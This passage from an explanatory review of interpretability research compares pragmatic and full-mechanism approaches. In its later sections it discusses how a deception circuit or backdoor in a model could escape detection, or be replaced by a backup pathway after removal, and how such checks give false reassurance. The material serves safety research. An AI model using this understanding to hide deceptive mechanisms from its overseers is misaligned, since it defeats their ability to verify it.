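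The pragmatic approach has its own bias. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach compares interpretability with methods that don't have the extra work of looking inside the model. The research that survives will then be whatever did best on the task, even if other work produced more understanding. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may lead to larger breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. The team also notes that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which has been unusually successful at exploration, mostly uses objective tasks to check its findings at the end.

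### The case for full mechanisms

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural tests to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on new kinds of models if researchers know why it works.

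Gao points to progress on making circuits simpler. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for names have 64 channels each, or about 1,700 in all. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The researchers did this in new models trained to have very few connections, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model contains such simple circuits. Gao also says neurons outside the chosen circuits are usually much harder to understand.

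He thinks small models are useful because they let researchers start with few preconceptions. If a method could explain all of GPT-1, the patterns it revealed might help explain GPT-2. This is a direct reply to the complaint about toy tasks, but it holds only if larger models reuse those patterns.

One commenter doubted that anybody could reach full understanding, because being sure about even a single answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model, and so accounting for all its details. The commenter had once hoped for something less than proof, but became more pessimistic after researchers found attention heads that work against the right answer and components that take over when others fail, both in GPT-2 small on a task chosen for its simplicity. Gao himself says that every current method scores zero on the strictest available measures.

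### What an expected mechanism can hide

The choice between these approaches matters most when researchers want to show that a model does not do something. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, although one could be in the other 70%. They recommend a narrower claim that names the parts the team searched.

Examining more of the model doesn't help if researchers don't recognise what they find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Let $q$ be the chance that such a mechanism is of a kind the researchers are looking for, and $d$ the chance that they detect it if it is. If they find nothing, the remaining chance that the model has one is

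$$\frac{0.1\,(1-qd)}{1-0.1\,qd}.$$

With $q=0.5$ and $d=0.8$, this is 6.3%. A perfect test of the same kinds of mechanism ($d=1$) would lower it only to 5.3%. Extending the search to $q=0.9$ with the original test would lower it to 3.0%. Once researchers have a reasonably good test, they may therefore gain more by looking for other kinds of mechanism than by improving the test.

Removing a known mechanism can also give false reassurance. Barez and colleagues warn that a team could remove a circuit for deception without noticing that another pathway had taken over its function, much as backup heads took over from the name movers in GPT-2 small.

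Some narrower checks do not require researchers to guess a mechanism. For instance, researchers have detected hidden backdoor behaviour from a model's activations without explaining how the model produced it. But they still need to know what kind of behaviour they are looking for, and a check developed on one model may fail on another. Nanda told Wiblin that he does not expect interpretability, or any other method, to detect deception reliably on its own, and he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards.

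In their review, Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic work as easy to apply to large models and moderately robust to deception. They rate full reverse-engineering as hard to apply but highly robust, and automated methods as less robust than either. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. They also say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer is largely untested.

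### Asking interpretations for predictions

Several recent proposals would make it harder to mistake a plausible explanation for a confirmed one. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a model translating "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must choose a gender for the doctor, and one neuron leads it to choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men. Only the first reading suggests bias. Researchers can find out which is right by testing the model on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, because the two readings predict different responses.

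Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by these standards, and none met all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models with built-in human concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The table does not cover circuits, which many reverse-engineering studies examine. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined papers that make causal claims, including claims about circuits. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on the assumptions that would justify such claims, and a two-person audit of 30 papers found the same gap. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. For an ablation, one assumption might be that no other component takes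 over the removed component's role.

The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues proposes five measures of an explanation's quality: whether it identifies the components that matter, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. Measuring coverage would partly address the problem of unreported failures, because researchers would have to report the inputs on which their explanation does not work. The review does not include a measure of whether anyone predicted the mechanism.

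Registration would fill that gap. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI conferences and journals start requiring it, but acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful. A common worry is that registration would discourage accidental discoveries. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that researchers could still explore freely, as long as they label the results exploratory.

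Researchers could test their findings on data they have not yet seen. Li and Sreedhar have prepared for this in their study of the rules that language models lose during training. They trained three more models with the same settings but different random seeds, and are keeping the results unopened until they test a further set of registered predictions.
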